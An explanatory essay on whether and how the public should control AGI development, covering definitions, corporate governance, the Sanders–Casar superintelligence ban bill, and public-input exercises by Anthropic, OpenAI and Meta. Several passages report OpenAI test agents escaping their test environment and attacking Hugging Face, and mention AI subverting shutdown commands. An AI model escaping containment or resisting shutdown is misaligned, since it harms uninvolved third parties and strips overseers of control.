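# Democratic control of AGI development, and what AI developers' public statements commit them to

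## What would be decided, by whom, and what "democratic" means here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have said they intend to build it. Democratic control of AGI development would mean that the public or its representatives choose which questions to decide and make decisions that the companies must follow. The companies now make most of these decisions themselves, subject to limited law and more extensive voluntary agreements.

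### AGI, superintelligence and the public's stake

Developers and researchers define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI and Democracy* (2023), an essay by the philosopher Lazar and the former White House official Pascal, requires a system to at least match the median human at every cognitive function. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares systems with a well-educated adult, scoring them from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Other definitions use economic thresholds. *AGI*, a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists one threshold of $100 billion in profits and another of 10% growth in world GDP.

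The choice matters once a law or contract depends on it, because a system might pass one test years before another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the educated-adult test to published results from 2024 and 2025 and finds that none of the systems qualified as AGI. They did well on knowledge but badly on more basic abilities, especially long-term memory.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, but official US documents now use the term much more broadly. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The legal meaning stays the same for now, according to *What's In A Name* (2026), a note on the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter. In a federal press release, the term may therefore cover an ordinary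 chatbot.

AGI is a public matter because its effects would reach people who had no part in making it. METR mentions possible gains in medicine, energy and science, and possible harms ranging from lost wages to biological weapons and AI systems that escape human oversight. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions that strengthen the case for handing a decision to a democratic process: it harms or benefits third parties, they cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting them. AGI would meet all three on almost any forecast. A small, early example of such effects on a third party came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no say in how OpenAI ran the tests. According to Not For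 Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. People still dispute whether effects like these mean that nobody may build AGI without public consent.

### Six decisions and who takes them

AGI development involves at least six decisions: whether to build AGI, how fast, with what safeguards, with what values, who gets access to it, and who gets the gains. A person can want public control of some of these decisions but not others.

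Company executives decide whether to build AGI. OpenAI's charter commits it to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and it needs no federal licence to try. An executive order of June 2, 2026 invites American developers to submit their strongest models for government testing but rules out mandatory approval, as The Decoder reported in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Investors have leverage because training is expensive. In late 2024 they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more conventional for-profit, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025.

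The executives answer to boards. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a nonprofit foundation that appoints the directors of the for-profit business and can replace them at any time. The business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Nearly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the business, and voters have no say at any level of this structure.

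Executives also set the pace of development, though in practice much of it depends on judgement calls employees make under pressure. On June 27, 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4; the company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. After the attack, OpenAI paused part of its work on its next model, then restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain notes that nobody outside the company knows whether the board's safety committee had any role in the decisions leading up to the attack.

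Safeguards involve more parties. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, writes its own safety framework, which is a published policy on which capabilities trigger which protections. At OpenAI, a committee of the foundation's board can halt a release even where the risk thresholds would permit it. Delaware's attorney general secured that term during the restructuring, as Transformer reported in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally requested a delay twice. Under a state law, SB 53, California can penalise OpenAI if the company breaks a governance framework that it wrote itself. Federal officials have mostly relied on companies' agreement. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The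 president called this approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

A model's values, such as what it refuses to do and how it handles a political argument, come from rules that company staff write and train into it. Some companies have asked members of the public for suggestions.

Decisions about who gets access to AI models have begun to move towards government. Anthropic chose the first users of its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. It gave access to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and 200 by June. Under the June executive order, companies that join the voluntary scheme also "collaborate with the Federal Government" to pick who gets early access. The order contains no criteria for the choice, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

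The gains go to shareholders first. When OpenAI's restructuring closed, the foundation held 26% of the business, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Legislatures could redistribute part of the gains through taxes, and they are the only democratic bodies with influence over the sixth decision.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies have used the flattering word "democratise" for changes to quite different items on this list. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the word.

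Democratising the *use* of AI means making it available to many people. Microsoft had this in mind when it promised to "infuse every application that we interact with" with intelligence. Democratising *development* means letting more people help to design and build AI systems. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers around the world built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising *profits* means distributing the money from AI more widely. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to donate a meaningful share of its profits once they passed a set fraction of world output, such as 1%. Democratising *governance* means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, including how far to democratise its use, development and profits.

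A company can give many people access to AI without giving them any say in how it is governed. Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download and modify, under the motto "AI by the people, for the people". Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, warned against letting "a centralised, unelected entity" control the most powerful technology in the world. Yet Stability AI itself decided to release the model. A user in Vietnam gained a tool, and perhaps the means to rebuild it, but had no say in that decision. As Seger and colleagues point out, Mostaque was defending his company's choice and did not address who should make such choices.

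The meanings of "democratic" can also conflict. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit much from using an AI system that designs drugs, but others could use it to design poisons. A public that understood this might vote to let only licensed laboratories use the system and to share out the resulting medicines. Democratic governance would then restrict use. Seger and colleagues hold that governance should prevail in such a case, because wide access is good only to the extent that the people it affects would want it. A libertarian will object that adults should choose their own tools without needing a majority's permission. Ovadya and colleagues concede most of this but make exceptions for systemic effects and serious harm to others. These exceptions fit AGI well but image generators less well, so the argument for public governance of image generators is weaker.

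### Input, control and the agenda

A company can open its decisions to the public and still give away very little power. With democratic input, members of the public advise on questions that someone else has chosen and may decide against their advice. Under democratic control, the public or its representatives choose the questions, and the developer must obey the answers. Lazar and Pascal describe this as a difference in who sets the agenda, because a company that accepts input has already decided where input is welcome.

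Ovadya and colleagues turn this difference into a scale, modelled on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules |
| 1 | Informs: it advises when the company wishes, on a question the company sets | A panel makes recommendations, which the company interprets |
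| 2 | Specifies: it produces a finished decision, which the company can amend or veto only by a procedure fixed in advance | The panel's rules apply unless the company vetoes them |
| 3 | Binds: the company has no veto, provided the decision is feasible | The panel's rules apply |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a stated condition occurs, and binds | A new panel meets whenever a model is due for deployment |
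| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes run | Public bodies decide what triggers a panel |

Ovadya and colleagues place two of the best-known company exercises at level 1, where the public's input only informs the company. In one, in 2023, Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for a model. Anthropic edited the results, trained a research model on them, and later used one clause in training a model that it released. The other is Meta's Community Forums on AI. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 because its rulings on individual posts are binding, but Meta never designed it to represent the public. The scale measures only how much power has shifted, so a body can rank high without being democratic.

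Level 3 gives people less control than it may seem to, because the company still picks the question. It could grant a citizens' panel a binding vote on a chatbot's tone and never ask the panel whether to train the next model. The power to decide which options people vote on, and in what order, is called agenda control.

The order in which options are put to a vote can decide the outcome, even when every vote is fair. Suppose three equal blocs of voters must choose between building AGI now, building it only under licence, and halting. The first bloc prefers them in that order. The second prefers a licence, then a halt, then building now. The third prefers a halt, and ranks a licence last because it thinks licensing would entrench the leading companies. In votes on two options at a time, building now beats the licence by two blocs to one, the licence beats a halt, and a halt beats building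 now. If the winner of the first vote then faces the remaining option, the remaining option always wins, so whoever sets the order can pick the outcome.

A decision is legitimate if people who disagree with it have reason to accept it, even if it is wrong. Seger and colleagues describe legitimacy as acceptance that the process was fair and well considered. That is slightly different, since people sometimes accept a rigged process or reject a sound one. A company that wants legitimacy for a contested choice therefore needs a process that would hold up if those who opposed the choice examined it.

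### Who decides when the public decides

The public can act in three ways. One is a referendum, in which citizens vote on the question themselves. Everyone has an equal vote, but someone must reduce the question to a few options, and most voters will have had little time to study them.

Elected representatives can pass laws or set up a regulatory agency. These institutions already exist and can compel obedience. Seger and colleagues list two drawbacks: such efforts can get caught up in existing political disputes, and they apply only within a country's borders. A third drawback is their distance from voters. For example, an elected president's officials were in charge of the White House framework for testing AI models, which was finalised in August 2026. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by mid-October the White House had still not released the text for citizens to read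 or made clear which models it covered.

Organisers choose the members of a citizens' panel by lot (sortition), within groups such as age and region, so that the panel resembles the population. Members hear experts and argue with one another before they decide. Open consultations mostly attract people who already care about the issue, and selection by lot avoids this problem. A panel can also draw its members from many countries. But members are not elected, and citizens who dislike the result cannot vote them out.

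The choice of route does not determine how much power the public gets. For example, a government can ignore an advisory referendum, and a company can agree to be bound by the decisions of a panel of a hundred members of the public.

### Hopes and promises

Companies have said a lot about giving the public such power. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make AI safety decisions. How much such a statement commits a company to depends on whether it is an aspiration or a pledge. An aspiration expresses a hope, with no named act, date or test of failure. A company makes a pledge when it says it will do a specific thing, whether or not anyone can enforce it.

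If a company says "We hope that all of humanity will guide the path to AGI", it has stated an aspiration, and nothing it did would count as breaking it. A
 statement such as "We will not begin training our next model until a citizens' panel has voted to allow it" is a pledge that an outsider could catch the company breaking.

In its charter, OpenAI writes, "We commit to use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all. The word "commit" suggests a pledge, but OpenAI doesn't specify any action in that sentence by which a reader could judge whether it had kept the pledge. Whether democratic decision-making can govern the development of AGI is therefore a separate question from whether developers have committed to letting it do so.

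## The view that AGI should not be built without public consent

Some philosophers, campaigners and politicians hold that no one should build AGI until the public has agreed to it. On this view, a company that asks people how its model should behave has already made the main decision, whether to build AGI, without them.

### A green light before guardrails

Lazar and Pascal start from the premise that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, at least through their representatives. They argue that AGI could disrupt economies, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, and that its arrival is not inevitable. A few people at a few companies are deciding for everyone else whether to build it, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic". They object that public debate has dealt only with guardrails, meaning rules to limit the harm AGI does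 once someone builds it. They want the public to approve AGI before anyone builds it.

Lazar and Pascal argue that better corporate governance would not be enough. A board of directors cannot represent all the societies that AGI would change, however public-spirited its members are. Inviting the public's input is also insufficient, because the company still sets the agenda. For example, the public's interest in how a company gathers and filters training data will predictably conflict with investors' returns. Once investors have put in tens of billions of dollars, Lazar and Pascal expect the investors' interests to prevail under any corporate structure. Even if the public consented to AGI, they would want a well-funded public laboratory to work alongside the private ones.

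Lazar and Pascal also have an argument that doesn't depend on AI killing anyone. Suppose AGI is safe and does what people tell it to. If it is better than most people at every cognitive task, it will probably also be better at governing, which means writing, applying and enforcing rules. Clubs, workplaces and government agencies would each have a reason to hand over some of this work, and later they would be tempted to let the system choose which problems to work on. Democracy could end this way without anyone voting to end it. Lazar and Pascal don't expect human supervisors to prevent this, because decades of research on automation show that people who only monitor a machine tend not to intervene when they should.

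If this argument is right, a public that agrees to AGI risks losing the power to change its mind, which is a good reason to ask for its consent beforehand. But the argument depends on a prediction about how institutions will behave, and laws could change that behavior. A legislature could forbid agencies to delegate certain decisions to AI, as constitutions already forbid officials to delegate some of theirs. So this part of the case supports strict limits on the use of AGI at least as well as it supports a refusal to build it.

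Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can decline a technology. It is a weak precedent for AGI because few investors stood to profit from cloning people, and no government feared that a rival would do it first. Investors' hopes of profit and governments' fear of rivals both create intense pressure to build AGI.

### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument for public consent has four premises:

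1. Anyone who would expose other people to a grave risk owes them a say in whether to take it.
2. AGI would expose everyone to a grave risk.
3. A few companies are imposing that risk now, by trying to build AGI.
4. When the harm might be irreversible, the answer is no until the people at risk have said yes.

It follows that companies should not build AGI until the public agrees.

The first premise is a version of what democratic theorists call the all-affected principle. The political scientist Robert Dahl stated it in *After the Revolution?* (1970): everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to take part in that government. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can draw up the list of voters in advance, because which people a decision affects depends on what the decision turns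 out to be. His solution was to include everyone whom any of the possible decisions might affect. For many questions that means nearly everybody on Earth, which seems excessive for a zoning dispute but suits decisions about AGI fairly well.

But being affected by a decision cannot by itself entitle someone to a vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, yet none of them is entitled to a vote on it. Defenders of the consent view can accept this, because their premise concerns only grave risks. An AI system that kills people or strips them of political power takes away something that was theirs, whereas a rejected suitor never had a claim to the marriage.

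Even the narrower premise must account for everyday risks, since drivers and power stations kill people who never agreed to the risk. The usual answer is that legislatures have permitted driving and power generation and set rules for both. No legislature has considered AGI and approved it. But in a free society, people can normally do whatever the law does not forbid. The consent view reverses that presumption for one technology, so it needs the second premise to be true.

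Much of the evidence for the second premise is testimony. Sanders and Casar, the sponsors of a bill discussed below, circulated statements from AI company employees who support it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) included some of them. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The argument needs only the weaker claim, because even a modest chance of catastrophe is a grave risk. But statements from two supporters chosen by the bill's sponsors are weak evidence of what most AI researchers think, and anyone who considers the danger far-fetched will reject this premise.

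The argument depends most on its fourth premise. People could be owed a say without being owed a veto, since a say could mean just a hearing or one vote among millions. The proposed reason for a veto is that accepting AGI may be irreversible, while a public that refuses it this year can still accept it next year.

Public consent to AGI has to mean approval through a fair collective procedure, because no one can opt out of AGI individually the way a patient can refuse an operation. If 60% of the public agreed to it, the other 40% would run the risk against their will. Collective approval is a familiar and respectable standard, but it is weaker than the comparison with medicine suggests.

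### From an open letter to a bill

The idea entered politics through open letters. In 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not quickly agree to one. They wrote that decisions such as whether to build minds that might replace people "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to an earlier Sanders bill, quotes this passage.

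The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025. Its signatories, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and there was also "strong public buy-in". Either scientists or the public could therefore keep the prohibition in place, even if the other group wanted it lifted. The wording leaves open how to establish buy-in, and an opinion poll, a referendum and an act of Congress could give different results.

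The Statement is also narrower than Lazar and Pascal's position. It covers only superintelligence, so a company could build AI that matches human abilities without seeking public consent. How much this matters depends on how quickly such a system could help build a more powerful successor.

In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, turned the idea into a bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that he and Steve Bannon, the right-wing populist, had allied against data centres. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, American communities voted on about 45 local measures concerning data centres in November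 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. But the voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so these results don't show that they rejected AGI.

In September 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders argued for public consent in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from his office: "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future."

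The bill has a permanent part and a temporary one. The permanent part would make it illegal to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute artificial superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The definition covers any AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It also covers any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, even if it doesn't outperform people in most domains. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement.

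The temporary part would pause work on advanced AI, which the House version generally defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Companies would then need its permission to develop or release advanced models.

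The department would enforce both parts. It could inspect models and order a company to disconnect one from the internet, alter it or disable it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

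The bill does not fit the consent argument neatly. The Statement's signatories wanted a prohibition that could end when the public was ready. Sanders and Casar would make theirs permanent, with no referendum or citizens' panel that could lift it. As Landes points out, Congress would have to act again to reverse it. The public would consent through elected representatives, who would first ban superintelligence and might one day allow it. An appointed secretary, advised by scientists, would decide on advanced AI short of superintelligence. That is closer to licensing, which many people support without wanting any ban.

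The bill was still in committee in November. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in that month's midterm elections, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence," could veto it.

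### Delay also costs lives

In an essay of November 30, 2026, quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that AI would bring great benefits. If AGI would speed up medical research, some people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived.

About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or just under 0.4% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Counting only people now living, a year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than roughly 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would cut that risk from 10% to 9% should accept the delay, but someone who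 thinks the risk is only 0.1% should not, because even eliminating it would save fewer lives than the delay would lose.

A pause has no benefit if it produces no safety research. The length of the pause under the Sanders and Casar bill is also unknown, because it would end when the department was fully staffed. A president could prolong it indefinitely by leaving posts unfilled.

Defenders of consent can grant all of this and reply that companies have no right to make the trade on other people's behalf. A person with an incurable disease might accept a large risk for the chance of a cure, a healthy parent might not, and both should be able to vote on it. Defenders can add that a ban on superintelligence would still allow much useful AI. Tom's Guide notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Their reply is a good answer to the claim that companies should decide,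 but it doesn't show that the default should be not to build while the public makes up its mind. Waiting is also irreversible for people who die in the meantime, which weakens the asymmetry behind the fourth premise.

### One country's refusal does not bind the others

Amodei's other reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If Americans refuse AGI and another government builds it anyway, Americans still face the risk and lose whatever influence they had over how it is built.

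Sanders and Casar anticipated this. Their bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls so that nobody builds superintelligence anywhere. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, another release from Sanders' office, reports two statements from early 2026 that suggest company leaders would go along with joint restraint. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

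Whether such statements help depends on what the parties want. If each would prefer that everyone stop, and keeps racing only for fear of stopping alone, an agreement with reliable inspections could satisfy all of them. If even one would rather win the race than see everyone stop, it has a reason to cheat, and the agreement needs penalties as well as inspections. Conditional offers are easy to make and don't reveal which situation we are in. Trump's speech suggests that the current US government, at least, prefers to win.

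The objection is strong against a country that stops alone and weaker against one that offers to stop if others will. It also counts against approval by a single country, because if one country's refusal does not bind the rest of the world, its consent doesn't either. A vote of Congress in favour of AGI would expose people in Kenya and Brazil to a risk they had never accepted, and the all-affected principle gives them the same claim to a say as Americans. No existing institution could ask everyone affected. Taken literally, the consent view rules out AGI until one can, but many of its supporters would accept approval by national governments and a treaty between them.

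### Consenting to something nobody can define

The public cannot consent to AGI without knowing what it is, and the sponsors' own drafting shows how hard it is to define. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published on September 3 by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", including AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. By September 23, the definition required AI to exceed human performance across most domains. The first wording would have banned AGI itself, while the second arguably permits AI that only equals human performance, although the rules on advanced AI could still apply to it. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its computing threshold for advanced AI ten times higher than the sponsors' bill does, at 10²⁶ operations, and includes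 long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence, according to a summary by Congress Docket, an unofficial legislative tracker.

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, goes further and argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' announcement gives this some support. It lists systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those to be banned, and it cites the evasion of restrictions by OpenAI's agents in July as a reason for the ban. Escaping a test environment differs from resisting shutdown, but the two are similar enough that a company could not be sure whether the bill would ban its current models.

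Supporters can reply that vagueness is a reason not to go ahead. A surgeon who cannot tell a patient what an operation will do has not obtained her consent, and should find out more before operating. The Statement's first condition similarly requires scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe and controllable before it can go ahead. The public could also consent in stages, approving each step once it was clear enough to describe.

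But consent in stages only works if somebody can tell what the next step will bring. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to do this reliably, according to a Common Dreams report on their criticism of Amodei's proposal to regulate models case by case. The same ignorance would hamper a public vote on each new model and the department that Sanders and Casar want to create. Someone who thinks the danger is grave therefore has a reason to keep refusing consent, while someone who doubts it will object that no technology could pass this test, because some effects of a new system only become clear once people have built and used it.

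## The view that companies should build AI and the public should shape its values

Some supporters of public involvement want companies to keep building AGI and to let the public help decide how the resulting systems behave. They don't ask companies to wait for permission to build it, and they think a company can start sharing power now, with the staff and tools it already has.

### The case for starting with behaviour

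Few people can judge how to train a large AI model, but most can judge how it should treat them. Engineers have no special authority on whether a chatbot should give medical advice or criticise a politician whom half the country admires, because the answers depend on values. Ovadya and colleagues agree that laypeople should not make technical decisions, but they argue that many choices about AI are not purely technical and that citizens' assemblies have reached informed decisions on similarly complex problems.

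Companies can put the answers to use quickly. Anthropic trains its models with constitutional AI, a method that starts from a "constitution", or list of principles in ordinary language. The model writes pairs of responses to a prompt, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle, and further training makes responses of that kind more likely. Changing the principles therefore changes the training. The older method relies on large numbers of ratings by paid workers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than those workers' choices.

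Companies can give the public a say in their AI's values without waiting for legislation. Ovadya and colleagues point out that companies can decide faster than governments can regulate and know more about their own systems. A company's panel could also include people from countries whose governments don't consult them.

The moral argument starts from the premise that people will not agree on one set of true values, so a company cannot simply look them up. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) takes up the philosopher Iason Gabriel's proposal to look instead for principles that people widely consider fair, chosen by a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage.

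A model's values may also matter more than most company policies. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) argues that whoever shapes a model's constitution shapes the model, and that a few private actors now hold this power. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, expects public opposition to AI to grow if they do not share it.

### OpenAI's grants for democratic processes

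OpenAI took up the idea in May 2023. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), it offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design and test a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and report by October. The programme was more modest than what co-founder Sam Altman had talked about in 2016, which was letting people around the world elect representatives to a governing board.

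OpenAI supplied a list of possible questions, including how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes and whom an image generator should draw when a user types only "a CEO". Teams could also write their own questions. The results would not be binding, "at least for now", and OpenAI said the answers mattered less than better methods for reaching them.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied for the grants. Some of its findings support the view that ordinary people can help shape AI's values. A team called Collective Dialogues had Americans develop guidelines for AI assistants, including on the divisive subject of vaccine information. Every guideline won more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI.

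The teams also found problems with consulting the public. Many found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next, so a company that consults the public once may act on views that don't last. Some noticed that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how models behaved. An online panel can therefore make a company look more popular than it is. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, struggled to transcribe discussions because speech-recognition tools worked poorly in Tagalog and other local languages. In every Collective Dialogues session, a few people thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions for any reason, and they strongly disagreed with the results of majority votes.

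OpenAI released the teams' code and set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. It did not report that the grants led to changes in any model.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, went further in 2023 and trained a model on what the public said. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

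Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers began with 21 statements, seven of them based on ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything a constitution could not bring about, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. That left 275 statements. To choose among them, they sorted participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other:

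score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other supported would score 0.72 and just miss. If group A were twice as large as group B, and 95% of A but 40% of B supported a statement, about 77% of all participants would agree with it, but it would score only 0.38.

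*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because the larger group could not impose its wishes on the smaller one. But the scoring protects only people who vote together in large enough numbers to form a group. If 5% of each group belonged to a religious minority, and all of that minority objected to a statement that everyone else liked, the statement would still score 0.90 and pass easily.

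The finished public constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially disability.

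The models also handled awkward questions differently. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model more often declined to take a view on political opinion questions, so its answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. This isn't a failure, because people may want a chatbot to be more neutral than they are.

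Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution. In February 2025, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. A public vote on principles is worth less if nobody can check whether the model follows them. The process also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, which are often the real source of disagreement. For example, most people want a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, but they differ on what it should do when it can't be both.

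The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own deliberation method, criticises how little the participants knew. It cites contributions such as "AI should be more convenient" as evidence that the organisers had not explained the task or the limits of language models. The criticism is partly justified, since participants mostly voted on one another's one-line statements.

One clause from the exercise reached a released model, but Frazier wrote in June 2026 that no formal democratic oversight had shaped the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's main model.

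### Meta's forums and OpenAI's second attempt

When Meta was still called Facebook, it put some of its policies to a vote of users, but the effort failed because of low turnout, according to Frazier. Its Community Forums on AI avoid that problem by consulting a group meant to represent the population. The participants' conclusions inform Meta's policies and products, but Meta makes the decisions.

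OpenAI's next effort concerned its Model Spec, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes as the document defining how the company wants its models to behave. By February 2025 OpenAI had begun pilot studies with around 1,000 people. It published fuller results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). This study also had about 1,000 participants, who lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

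Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers based on its interpretation of the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

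OpenAI used an AI system and a researcher to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. The AI system looked for patterns and tested possible rewordings, while the researcher read what people had written. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and the company acknowledges that this probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. So some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and participants judged each answer without weighing its wider effects. For example, someone might approve of an erotic story written for an adult without thinking about how to keep it from children. OpenAI did not ask participants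 whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OpenAI presents this work as a beginning. It says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in such methods "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and how it behaves.

### How much power changed hands

None of these exercises gets beyond level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels scale, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 1, the public only informs the company. The reasons they get no further show what it would take for a company to give up more control.

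OpenAI's 2023 grants belong at level 0 or just above it. The funded teams designed ways to consult the public, but OpenAI had not tied their findings to any decision about a model.

The Model Spec study belongs at level 1, alongside Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums. It led to specific changes to the Model Spec, which is more than many consultations achieve. But the company decided afterwards which proposals to accept, and it had published no rules for making that decision.

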